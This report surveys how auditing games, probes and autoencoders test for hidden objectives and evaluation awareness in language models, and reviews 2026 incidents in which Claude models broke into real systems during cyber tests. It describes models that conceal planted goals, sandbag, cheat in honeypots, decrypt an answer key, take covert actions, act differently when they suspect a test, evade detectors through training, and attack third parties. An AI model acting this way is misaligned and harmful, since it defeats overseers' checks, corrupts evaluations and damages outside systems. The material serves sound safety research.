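An assessor usually has to use a probe or an autoencoder on a model whose flaws nobody knows yet. Good scores on labelled examples don't show that the tool will help find those flaws. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it.

Planting the flaw gives the researchers a known answer to check the method against. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that they need one because, when misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about the model and can't easily control for other explanations.

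### The design of an auditing game

One group trains a model organism, for example a shopping assistant that secretly favours one company, and then trains it to deny doing so. The group checks that the model shows the flaw in the intended situations and behaves normally in others. Investigators all get the same access, time and instructions, but only some get the interpretability method. Someone who knows the flaw grades their reports.

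benefit of the tool = success rate with it − success rate without it

The comparison needs investigators without the tool, because people can find some flaws just by chatting with the model. The organisers also have to decide in advance what counts as success, because an investigator might notice that the assistant keeps recommending one brand of shoes without discovering that it favours everything the company sells.

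### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the auditing game that most later work builds on. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had the objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model, describe how it acquired this objective. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal its reason for doing so.

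*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, the teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the one team without the data failed.

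Four teams are too few to measure how much the data helped. If one team was going to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The game does show that people can uncover a concealed objective, at least when they can read some of the text the model learned it from, but outside assessors rarely have that text.

### Replacing the teams with AI agents

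A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce, and a reliable comparison takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 15% from one of 3%, researchers need about 85 attempts with the tool and 85 without it.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with language model agents. A single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers also used the game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

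Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report a result that may explain why sparse autoencoders had seemed useful. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may have helped largely by letting the agents search for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text only, and gave them to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose Sonnet because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models, and noticing the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two researchers had graded 22 by hand and adjusted its instructions until its grades agreed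 with theirs.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the objective behind them.

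This is an improvement over the baseline, though the flaw may have suited the method. The model had read invented documents that named and explained its objective, so the verbalizer, which started as a copy of that model, had already learned terms for describing it. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may have no such name. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When the agents could search the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, searching worked well and adding the autoencoder did not improve the results.

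With a 15% success rate, a search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If an assessor initially put the chance of one at 10%, a single failed search would lower it only to 8.6%. If there were a hidden objective, at least one of ten independent runs would find it about 80% of the time, but the assessor would then have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones.

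### Spending the same effort on prompting

Anyone with access to a model's activations can also talk to the model, so an interpretability tool is worth using only if it adds something to careful prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different flaws, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. The researchers planted each flaw in some versions with example conversations and in others with 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

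The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. In every run it could chat with the target and had a budget of 25,000 tokens. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Each set-up had 16 runs on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

In the best set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the target model. In one, the target continued plain text outside the usual chat format. In another, it wrote the user's next message. In a third, the helper wrote the first words of an answer and the target continued it.

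| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Helper model and plain-text continuation | 58.0% |
| Helper model and invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model and chosen opening words | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The token budget didn't include the helper's work, so the comparison with ordinary chat isn't quite equal. But the interpretability tools' work was also outside the budget, and they were less effective than the helper. The tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

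A tool can make an investigator less effective by drawing attention to the wrong things. Models steered towards honesty often reported flaws they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these reports. In other cases, the agent failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

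Some tools also helped more in particular cases than they did on average. When one type of model was biased against AI regulation, the agent discovered the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it did so in 15 runs with each of two helper set-ups. A more capable investigator might get more out of all these tools, so an assessor should run the comparison with the agent or people who will carry out the real audit.

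Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) also got mixed results in *How to train your model organism*. They trained medical models to give answers biased by a patient's race, gender or age. Their investigator had 15 turns, and each use of an interpretability tool took up two of them, so a tool had to be more useful than the questions it replaced. All three tools helped find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the investigator slightly worse at finding the age bias. Prompting alone worked best on models whose chain of thought openly used the bias.

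### False alarms and other controls

Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. A tool that made every model look flawed could do well in such a test. An assessor needs to know how often the tool flags a model that doesn't have the flaw, so the test should include some models without flaws.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included such models in a test of Anthropic's own audits, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor, given two hours, classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and scores alone identified only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over so many transcripts obscured clear evidence in a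 few of them.

Five models are too few to measure error rates, however. The auditor raised no false alarms on the two benign models, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence, since an auditor with that rate would clear both models about 5% of the time (0.22²). By the same calculation, the detection rate could be as low as 37%, even though the auditor caught all three saboteurs. The auditor also saw some warning signs in the benign models, but not enough to call either a saboteur.

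The models without the flaw also need extra training, of a harmless kind. Otherwise a tool could succeed by detecting recent training instead of the flaw. Anthropic trained one of its benign models on documents based on the principles it sets for Claude. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose in tests. To confuse the other team, it could give any of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team tried ten detection methods, and none could reliably tell which models were underperforming.

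The control for a steering experiment is a random direction of the same size. Suppose that steering with a "deception" direction raises the share of runs in which a model lies from 10% to 30%. If random directions also raise it to about 28%, almost none of the effect is specific to the "deception" direction.

This comparison needs more than one random direction, because directions vary in their effects. If the chosen direction were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random directions one time in 20. Directions for unrelated properties make a stricter control, because the model probably uses them, whereas it may largely ignore a random one.

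The last control is to test the tool on a kind of flaw its developers have never seen. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools using models with six of the 14 flaws, so results on the other eight better indicate how the tools would perform on new flaws. Varying the training method is just as important, because tools that helped with models trained on documents often failed to help with models trained on conversations.

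### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave an obvious trace. The difference between the model's activations before and after this training may reveal what the examples were about, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A natural flaw might develop over months alongside everything else the model learns, and there may be no flawless version of the model for comparison.

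Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They made 61 versions of two small models, each with about a billion parameters, and gave every version one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points.

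The success of four interpretability methods still varied greatly between versions. No training method always produced the quirk that was easiest to detect. But quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data than when they added them afterwards. Mixing them in is probably closer to how a natural flaw arises. Quirks were generally much harder to detect in models trained on conversations that a quirky model had written. Larger models may behave differently, but these results are a strong reason not to trust a method just because it succeeded on one model organism.

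Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published model organisms and found that the training used to plant the flaws had damaged the models' other abilities. On average, they scored about 86% as high as the original model on chat quality. One answered only "yes" or "no" and couldn't give reasons for its decisions, so questioning it was useless. The researchers retrained all 80 with a gentler method. The logit lens, a simple tool that converts activations directly into likely words, tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to a model can make a tool look worse than it is.

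They also propose a way to reduce the damage by mixing some of the original model back in:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The model keeps all of the new training when q is 1 and returns to the original when q is 0. In one of the medical models, lowering q to 0.8 left the planted age bias about as common as before but made the model more like the original in other respects.

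Natural flaws may be easier to find for another reason. The AI Security Institute's models needed no planning to underperform, because they did so whenever the prompt lacked a password. The Institute points out that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, and this reasoning could reveal the deception.

A little evidence comes from flaws that nobody planted. The natural language autoencoder helped to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used it on cases where the model worked out that an answer was 24 but kept writing 48. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. In both cases the researchers could see the behaviour and were looking for its cause, which is much easier than finding a hidden objective with no visible symptoms.

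It therefore makes sense to give failure in these tests more weight than success. If a tool can't find flaws planted in otherwise sound models, an assessor has little reason to trust it to find flaws that arise naturally. If it finds several kinds of planted flaw across several training methods, it is worth using, but nobody knows how far its detection rate will fall on natural flaws.

### Training a model against its detector

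A detector that does well in a game can stop working if the developer later trains the model to pass it. The two-number probe from the earlier example, with weights (2, −1), gives the activation (3, 1) a deception score of 5. Suppose the model's later layers use only the first number to determine whether it lies. Training that penalises high scores can lower the first number, which makes the model more honest. But it can also raise the second number from 1 to 6, which reduces the score to 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 while the model lies exactly as before.

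Both solutions incur the same penalty, so if lying earns a higher reward on the task, training will tend to favour the one that keeps the lies. Something similar can happen even if the probe isn't used in training. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest probe score may select the version whose deception the probe is worst at detecting.

AuditBench provides some related evidence from direct questions rather than a probe. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, models trained on documents confessed their flaw on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger form of this training, the rates were about 2% and 1%, but the models still had their flaws. An assessor who relied on direct questions would have concluded that the models had improved greatly when they had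 hardly improved.

The researchers wanted the flaws to survive and included examples of them in the training, so the result doesn't show what would happen by default. But it shows that a model can learn to pass a test for a flaw and still have the flaw. An assessor should ask whether the developer used a detector in training or in choosing which version to release. If so, the assessor needs another detector that the developer didn't use for either purpose, preferably one that relies on different evidence.

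### The lack of common standards

Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a method works. Barez and colleagues reviewed the research in November 2026 and proposed a common framework for evaluating it. They cite recent calls for higher scientific standards, including reproducible and falsifiable claims. They also write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most important safety failures, particularly those that behavioural tests handle badly.

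The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* summarises the framework as five questions about an explanation: how accurately it identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains them, whether the findings are consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Barez and colleagues also stress that understanding a model doesn't by itself make it safe.

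These questions would help expose many of the weak explanations that researchers now accept. But none of the five directly addresses whether an assessor with the explanation will find more flaws than one who spends the same time prompting the model. For example, an accurate, complete and easily understood account of how a model plans its rhymes would not help a developer determine whether the model will give someone instructions for making a nerve agent.

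## Finding out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions the test. A model might refuse to give a nerve agent recipe partly because the request looks like a safety test. That refusal would be poor evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker whose request looks real. An assessor can vary the wording, language and tools, but every request is still part of a test.

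Like a typo, the appearance of a test is a property of the input that shouldn't affect behaviour but may. Black-box testing handles it badly. An assessor can run prompts with and without typos, but can't run a test that isn't a test. For any set of requests,

failure rate = a × r1 + (1 − a) × r2

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests when it suspects a test and on 2% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test on 90% of the assessor's requests but only 5% of real ones. The assessor will measure a failure rate of 0.29%, while the rate in real use is about 1.9%. More runs would make the 0.29% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate. If the model failed equally often in both cases, its suspicions wouldn't affect the result, however common they were. The assessor therefore has to measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, as well as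 how often it suspects one.

A model's awareness of a test is spoken if the model mentions the test in its chain of thought or answer, and unspoken if only its activations show signs of awareness. Spoken awareness is now common among leading models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark as models that speculated during evaluations that they were being tested.

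A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answer key. An assessor who saw only the score would have overestimated the model's ability to search.

The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long agent tasks in which the agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. For example, an agent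 might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

### Editing the chain of thought

When a model writes that it suspects a test, a researcher can delete the statement and check whether the model's behavior changes. This is a form of resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing the earlier text. If the model writes "this looks like a safety test" and then refuses the nerve agent request, the researcher removes that sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares how often it refuses with and without the sentence.

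Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reasoning about tests affects how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, takes covert actions, meaning actions it hides from the people it works for. Removing such reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

The two starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can only remove this reasoning from runs that contain it. After the removal, those runs had almost the same rate as the runs that had never mentioned a test, which is consistent with the reasoning explaining the whole difference. But inserting the reasoning into runs that lacked it reduced the difference by only about half. A sentence the model wouldn't have written may affect its behavior less, or something else in those runs may have encouraged covert action.

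Deleting a passage where the model suspects a test can also remove other content. If o3 wrote "this may be a test, so I should follow the rules", deleting the sentence would also remove the reminder about the rules. Useful controls would be to delete an unrelated passage of the same length, or to replace the suspicion with a statement that the request is real.

The true effect could also be larger than these figures, because whatever made o3 suspicious is still in the prompt after the edit. The model may continue to treat the situation as a test without writing that down, and the method can't remove this unwritten awareness. The method also requires access to the raw chain of thought and the ability to change it, which ordinary customers don't have.

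### Reading awareness from activations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the most detailed attempt to measure how often a model suspects a test without saying so. The company took transcripts from its automated audits, in which another model plays the user and invents the scenario, and removed those in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. A natural language autoencoder described the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply, because the model often stores information there about what it will say. A grader checked these descriptions for signs that the model suspected a test, such as a reference to a simulated safety evaluation.

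The researchers found no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in the other 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the model's words, and 0.3% in both. Apollo Research compares the 6.5% with the 0.8%, but the full rate of spoken awareness is 1.1%, which includes the turns that showed it in both.

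The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, but the autoencoder's descriptions showed awareness in only about a quarter of those. This may be partly because the model became suspicious later in the reply, after the one token that the autoencoder read. Even so, the method may also miss many cases in which the model suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

As a control, Anthropic looked at about 2,700 turns from its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Seven turns (about 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness, and none showed spoken awareness. The rate of unspoken awareness in the audits was about 25 times higher. But ordinary coding sessions rarely involve blackmail or weapons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method might raise more false alarms in real conversations where more is at stake.

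In an audit similar to the nerve agent example, Anthropic cast the model as a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and the user asked it to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused, and its reasoning was about nuclear proliferation. The autoencoder's description of the model's activations referred to a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". An assessor who read only the transcript would have concluded that the model refused because of the danger. That may still be right, because the description doesn't show that the model's suspicion of a test affected its decision.

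Anthropic built a second detector, a probe trained on pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a mention that it was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the autoencoder. Anthropic selected the uranium case and three other examples because both methods flagged them, so these examples aren't evidence that the methods usually agree.

The measured rate of unspoken awareness depends heavily on whether it is counted by turn, conversation or audit. It appeared in 6.5% of turns, 28.7% of conversations and most complete audits, which can contain many conversations. If turns were independent, a five-turn conversation would have a 28.5% chance of containing at least one flagged turn (1 − 0.935^5). Some audits also ended with open discussion of the evaluation, which raised the figure for complete audits further.

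Awareness of being tested was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, highly autonomous agents, and the discovery of wrongdoing during a routine task. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others. This is weak evidence that awareness had no effect, since the scenarios also differed in how tempting it was to misbehave.

### One flagged token in fifty

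For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different rule. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, used the autoencoder to describe the activation at each one, and counted the transcript as aware if a grader flagged even one description. If errors were independent, this rule would flag 4.9% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, and 39% at a rate of 1%. The real figures would be lower if errors cluster within a conversation, as they probably do because its tokens share a subject.

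Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the automatic grader agreed with them on 97%. A 3% error rate is far too high for a rule based on 50 tokens. The results on real conversations are more informative. The method flagged two of 50 Claude Code transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In those two cases, the method seems to have detected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief that the conversation was a test.

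The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor and reported that more than 5% of transcripts were flagged on ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. But the 4% comes from only two cases in 50, so the true noise floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence, while higher rates are more convincing. The team also used a harder control, real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get past safeguards. It found low but nonzero rates in its controls.

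The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model states it openly. One test checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In this scenario, Opus 4.6 stated such a suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected one. Sampling explains part of this. If a model expresses suspicion in 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has only an 18% chance of including one of them. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention a test.

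Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the rates only for comparison. If the method flags 20% of transcripts on one evaluation and 5% on another, the model probably suspects a test more often on the first. This doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

### Checking the readings without knowing the belief

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers varied factors that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected.

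They found higher rates in evaluations than in real conversations. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate then stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

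For the third check, researchers took the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test, subtracted its activations on a matched prompt that didn't, and used the difference to steer the model. Adding this difference raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. Steering had these effects even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test.

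All three results fit the explanation that the autoencoder detects the model's belief that it is being tested, but they fit almost as well if it detects text that resembles a test. Exam questions look different from real messages, and rewriting them removes the exam format along with the reason for suspicion. The steering check is partly circular because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. The descriptions might have mentioned tests only because the researchers had put that concept into the activation.

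A harder check would distinguish the model's belief that it is being tested from a prompt's resemblance to a test. For instance, students often paste real exam questions into chatbots. If the autoencoder's readings indicated a test for these prompts as often as in a real evaluation, while the model behaved as it does with other users, the readings would be tracking the prompt's format.

Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation takes far fewer resources, and a black-box tester can do it too. But the model can then look back over the whole conversation and combine clues that it hadn't connected while replying. The method also relies on an honest answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder for both reasons, although they say that simple probes might work as well.

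### Suppressing the representation

Signs that a model suspects a test don't show whether the suspicion changed its behavior. To find out, Anthropic repeated its automated audits on an early version of Mythos Preview while suppressing the suspicion by steering against it at every layer.

The researchers set the steering strength to a tenth of the average activation size, about the largest value that kept the text coherent. They made one direction from prompts in which an agent did or didn't recognise a test, another from prompts about whether anyone was monitoring the outputs, and a third from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed. For comparison, they used directions from pairs of prompts unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

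Suppression made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. Cooperation with harmful system prompts and unprompted deception rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering. According to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, the monitoring direction had the largest overall effect.

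This result is fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview. If the model had behaved well mostly because it thought it was being tested, suppressing that awareness should have changed its behaviour much more. But the suppression may have been incomplete, since the model could have recognised tests in some way that these directions don't capture.

The opposite error is also possible, because steering can change more than the belief. Suppose the first of two numbers in an activation represents suspicion of a test and the second represents wariness of the user. If prompts about tests also tend to involve manipulative users, the direction computed from the pairs might be (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Subtracting it from an activation of (1, 1) gives (0, 0.5), which removes the suspicion but also halves the wariness. If the model refuses only when the second number is above 0.6, it will now comply, even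 though its belief about being tested never influenced the refusal.

The increase in cooperation with misuse would fit both this explanation and the more worrying one. A direction based on trains can't rule this explanation out, because that direction presumably has nothing to do with wariness. Applying the same suppression to real conversations would help, because the model rarely suspects a test there and the suppression should therefore change little. If cooperation with real misusers rose by as much as it did in the tests, the steering would have to be affecting something other than suspicion of a test.

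Usually only developers can run this experiment, and Apollo Research wants them to let outside evaluators run it too. Outsiders who can't run it can still make the prompts more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour and apparent suspicion change.

### Results for the models of late 2026

Signs that Anthropic's models are aware of being tested have become more common since Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes significant rates of this awareness, which the models didn't always put into words.

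For its newest models, Anthropic gives each audit transcript to an investigator with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect a concrete choice the model made to its awareness of being evaluated. The table shows the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

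| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Fable 5.2, which the public can use, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the 43% figure probably applies to it too. That figure isn't comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and doesn't require any link to a choice.

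The new score is meant to capture the effect of awareness, but the judge infers that effect from readings and doesn't test it. There is reason to doubt the inference, because similar readings didn't help a judge predict which prompt changes would alter a model's behaviour in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. The score also leaves out whether the model would otherwise have behaved better or worse, and by how much. As cheema complains, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either for Mythos 5.2. In terms of the formula, the card contains evidence about a but almost none about the gap between r1 and r2. That gap is more important, and Anthropic's own principles for Claude seem to reflect this. Under them, the model may point out a suspected test but should behave consistently either way.

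*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some outside evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects a test. In November 2026, peralice ran Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" was added at the start of the prompt. The same line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

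The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative, but other observations are consistent with it. Fable 5.2 looked unusually honest across a larger set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. However, it did cheat on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't a honeypot. Its low cheating rate may therefore reflect how easily it recognises honeypots.

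Hsu and Arnesen's results seem to conflict with this. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation didn't significantly change their performance, but stating the evaluation's objective changed it a lot, with correct and incorrect objectives moving it in opposite directions. The difference could lie in the models or the tasks. It could also arise because the line that peralice added reveals part of the objective by stating that the benchmark measures the model's behaviour. A model told only that it is in a test has no information about whether to be careful or to finish the task by any means. Running the honeypot with a line that mentions only a benchmark, and again with one that says the benchmark measures coding speed, would help to separate the two explanations.

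*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which the performance of OpenAI's Astra depended on what the evaluation seemed to target. Astra did worse on safety-focused evaluations than on those that measured capability. If such a model does badly on a test of a dangerous task, it might be responding to the test's apparent purpose rather than lacking the ability.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company monitors models during training and internal use, and runs agents that look for misbehaviour. It has started to directly track how model behaviour differs between tests and real use, which doesn't require knowing what a model believes. Before release, the closest substitute is to build tests from real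 conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. These prompts contain fewer signs of a test, but an agent may still notice when its tools return inconsistent or implausible results.

### A model that waits until it is sure

Most of these methods try to make a model less suspicious that it is being tested. Brazilek and Ornament discuss a case in which that might not be enough. A model with a hidden goal could behave well whenever there was any chance of a test, and act on the goal only once it was confident that it was in real use. They call this confidence "deployment awareness". Suppose the model waits until it is 99% sure. These methods might lower its estimate of the chance of a test from 60% to 10%, but it would then be only 90% sure that it was in real use, so it would still behave well throughout the assessment. After release, a detail that no tester can fake, such as news from after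 the test date that the model can check in many places, might take it past 99%.

Nobody has rigorously measured deployment awareness. One difficulty is that any attempt to measure it also gives the model a reason to think it is being tested.

Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, so that a model could never be sure which it was in. This might deter a model that is hiding something, but it could make an honest model cause harm. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take risks that it would avoid in a real system, and in 2026 some models mistook real systems for simulated ones during cybersecurity evaluations.

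## What release testing missed in the 2026 cybersecurity evaluation incidents

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first said that the models had mistaken these systems for part of a simulation, but withdrew that explanation after investigating with edited reruns, direct questions and interpretability tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the findings.

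Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left access open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular ran the tests. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is normal in such tests, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope.

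Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's live database. When an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to someone else. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the task, but the command to stop didn't work and the model went on to attack a third party.

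Anthropic's first disclosure, quoted in Willison's *30th July 2026* (2026), reported six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This isn't the failure rate of a model that reaches the internet, because many of those runs probably never did. A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

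### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic's audits before release gave no sign of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic explains that it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. A model can solve an exercise that has such a solution without leaving the permitted network, and it doesn't have to decide whether a system it finds belongs to a stranger if the setting is obviously artificial.

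The existing tests used solvable exercises. Clean runs on those do not rule out a high failure rate on impossible ones, so more runs would not have helped. The incident runs were also long, each taking 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks and runs of thousands of turns to its audits.

The company had seen milder forms of the same behaviour. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to join in price-fixing after calling it unethical. An assessor could therefore have known that Claude models sometimes justify breaking a rule, but not how far one would go when it couldn't complete a long task.

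Run-to-run variation in test results may have hidden another warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen before. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A difference within run-to-run variation can still be real, and Anthropic would have needed more runs, or tests closer to the eventual incident, to find out whether this one was.

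### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In its July disclosure, Anthropic said that Claude had treated the real systems "as part of the exercise" and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its main evidence was that the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. A chain of thought can leave out things that influence a model's actions and can contain poor excuses for those actions.

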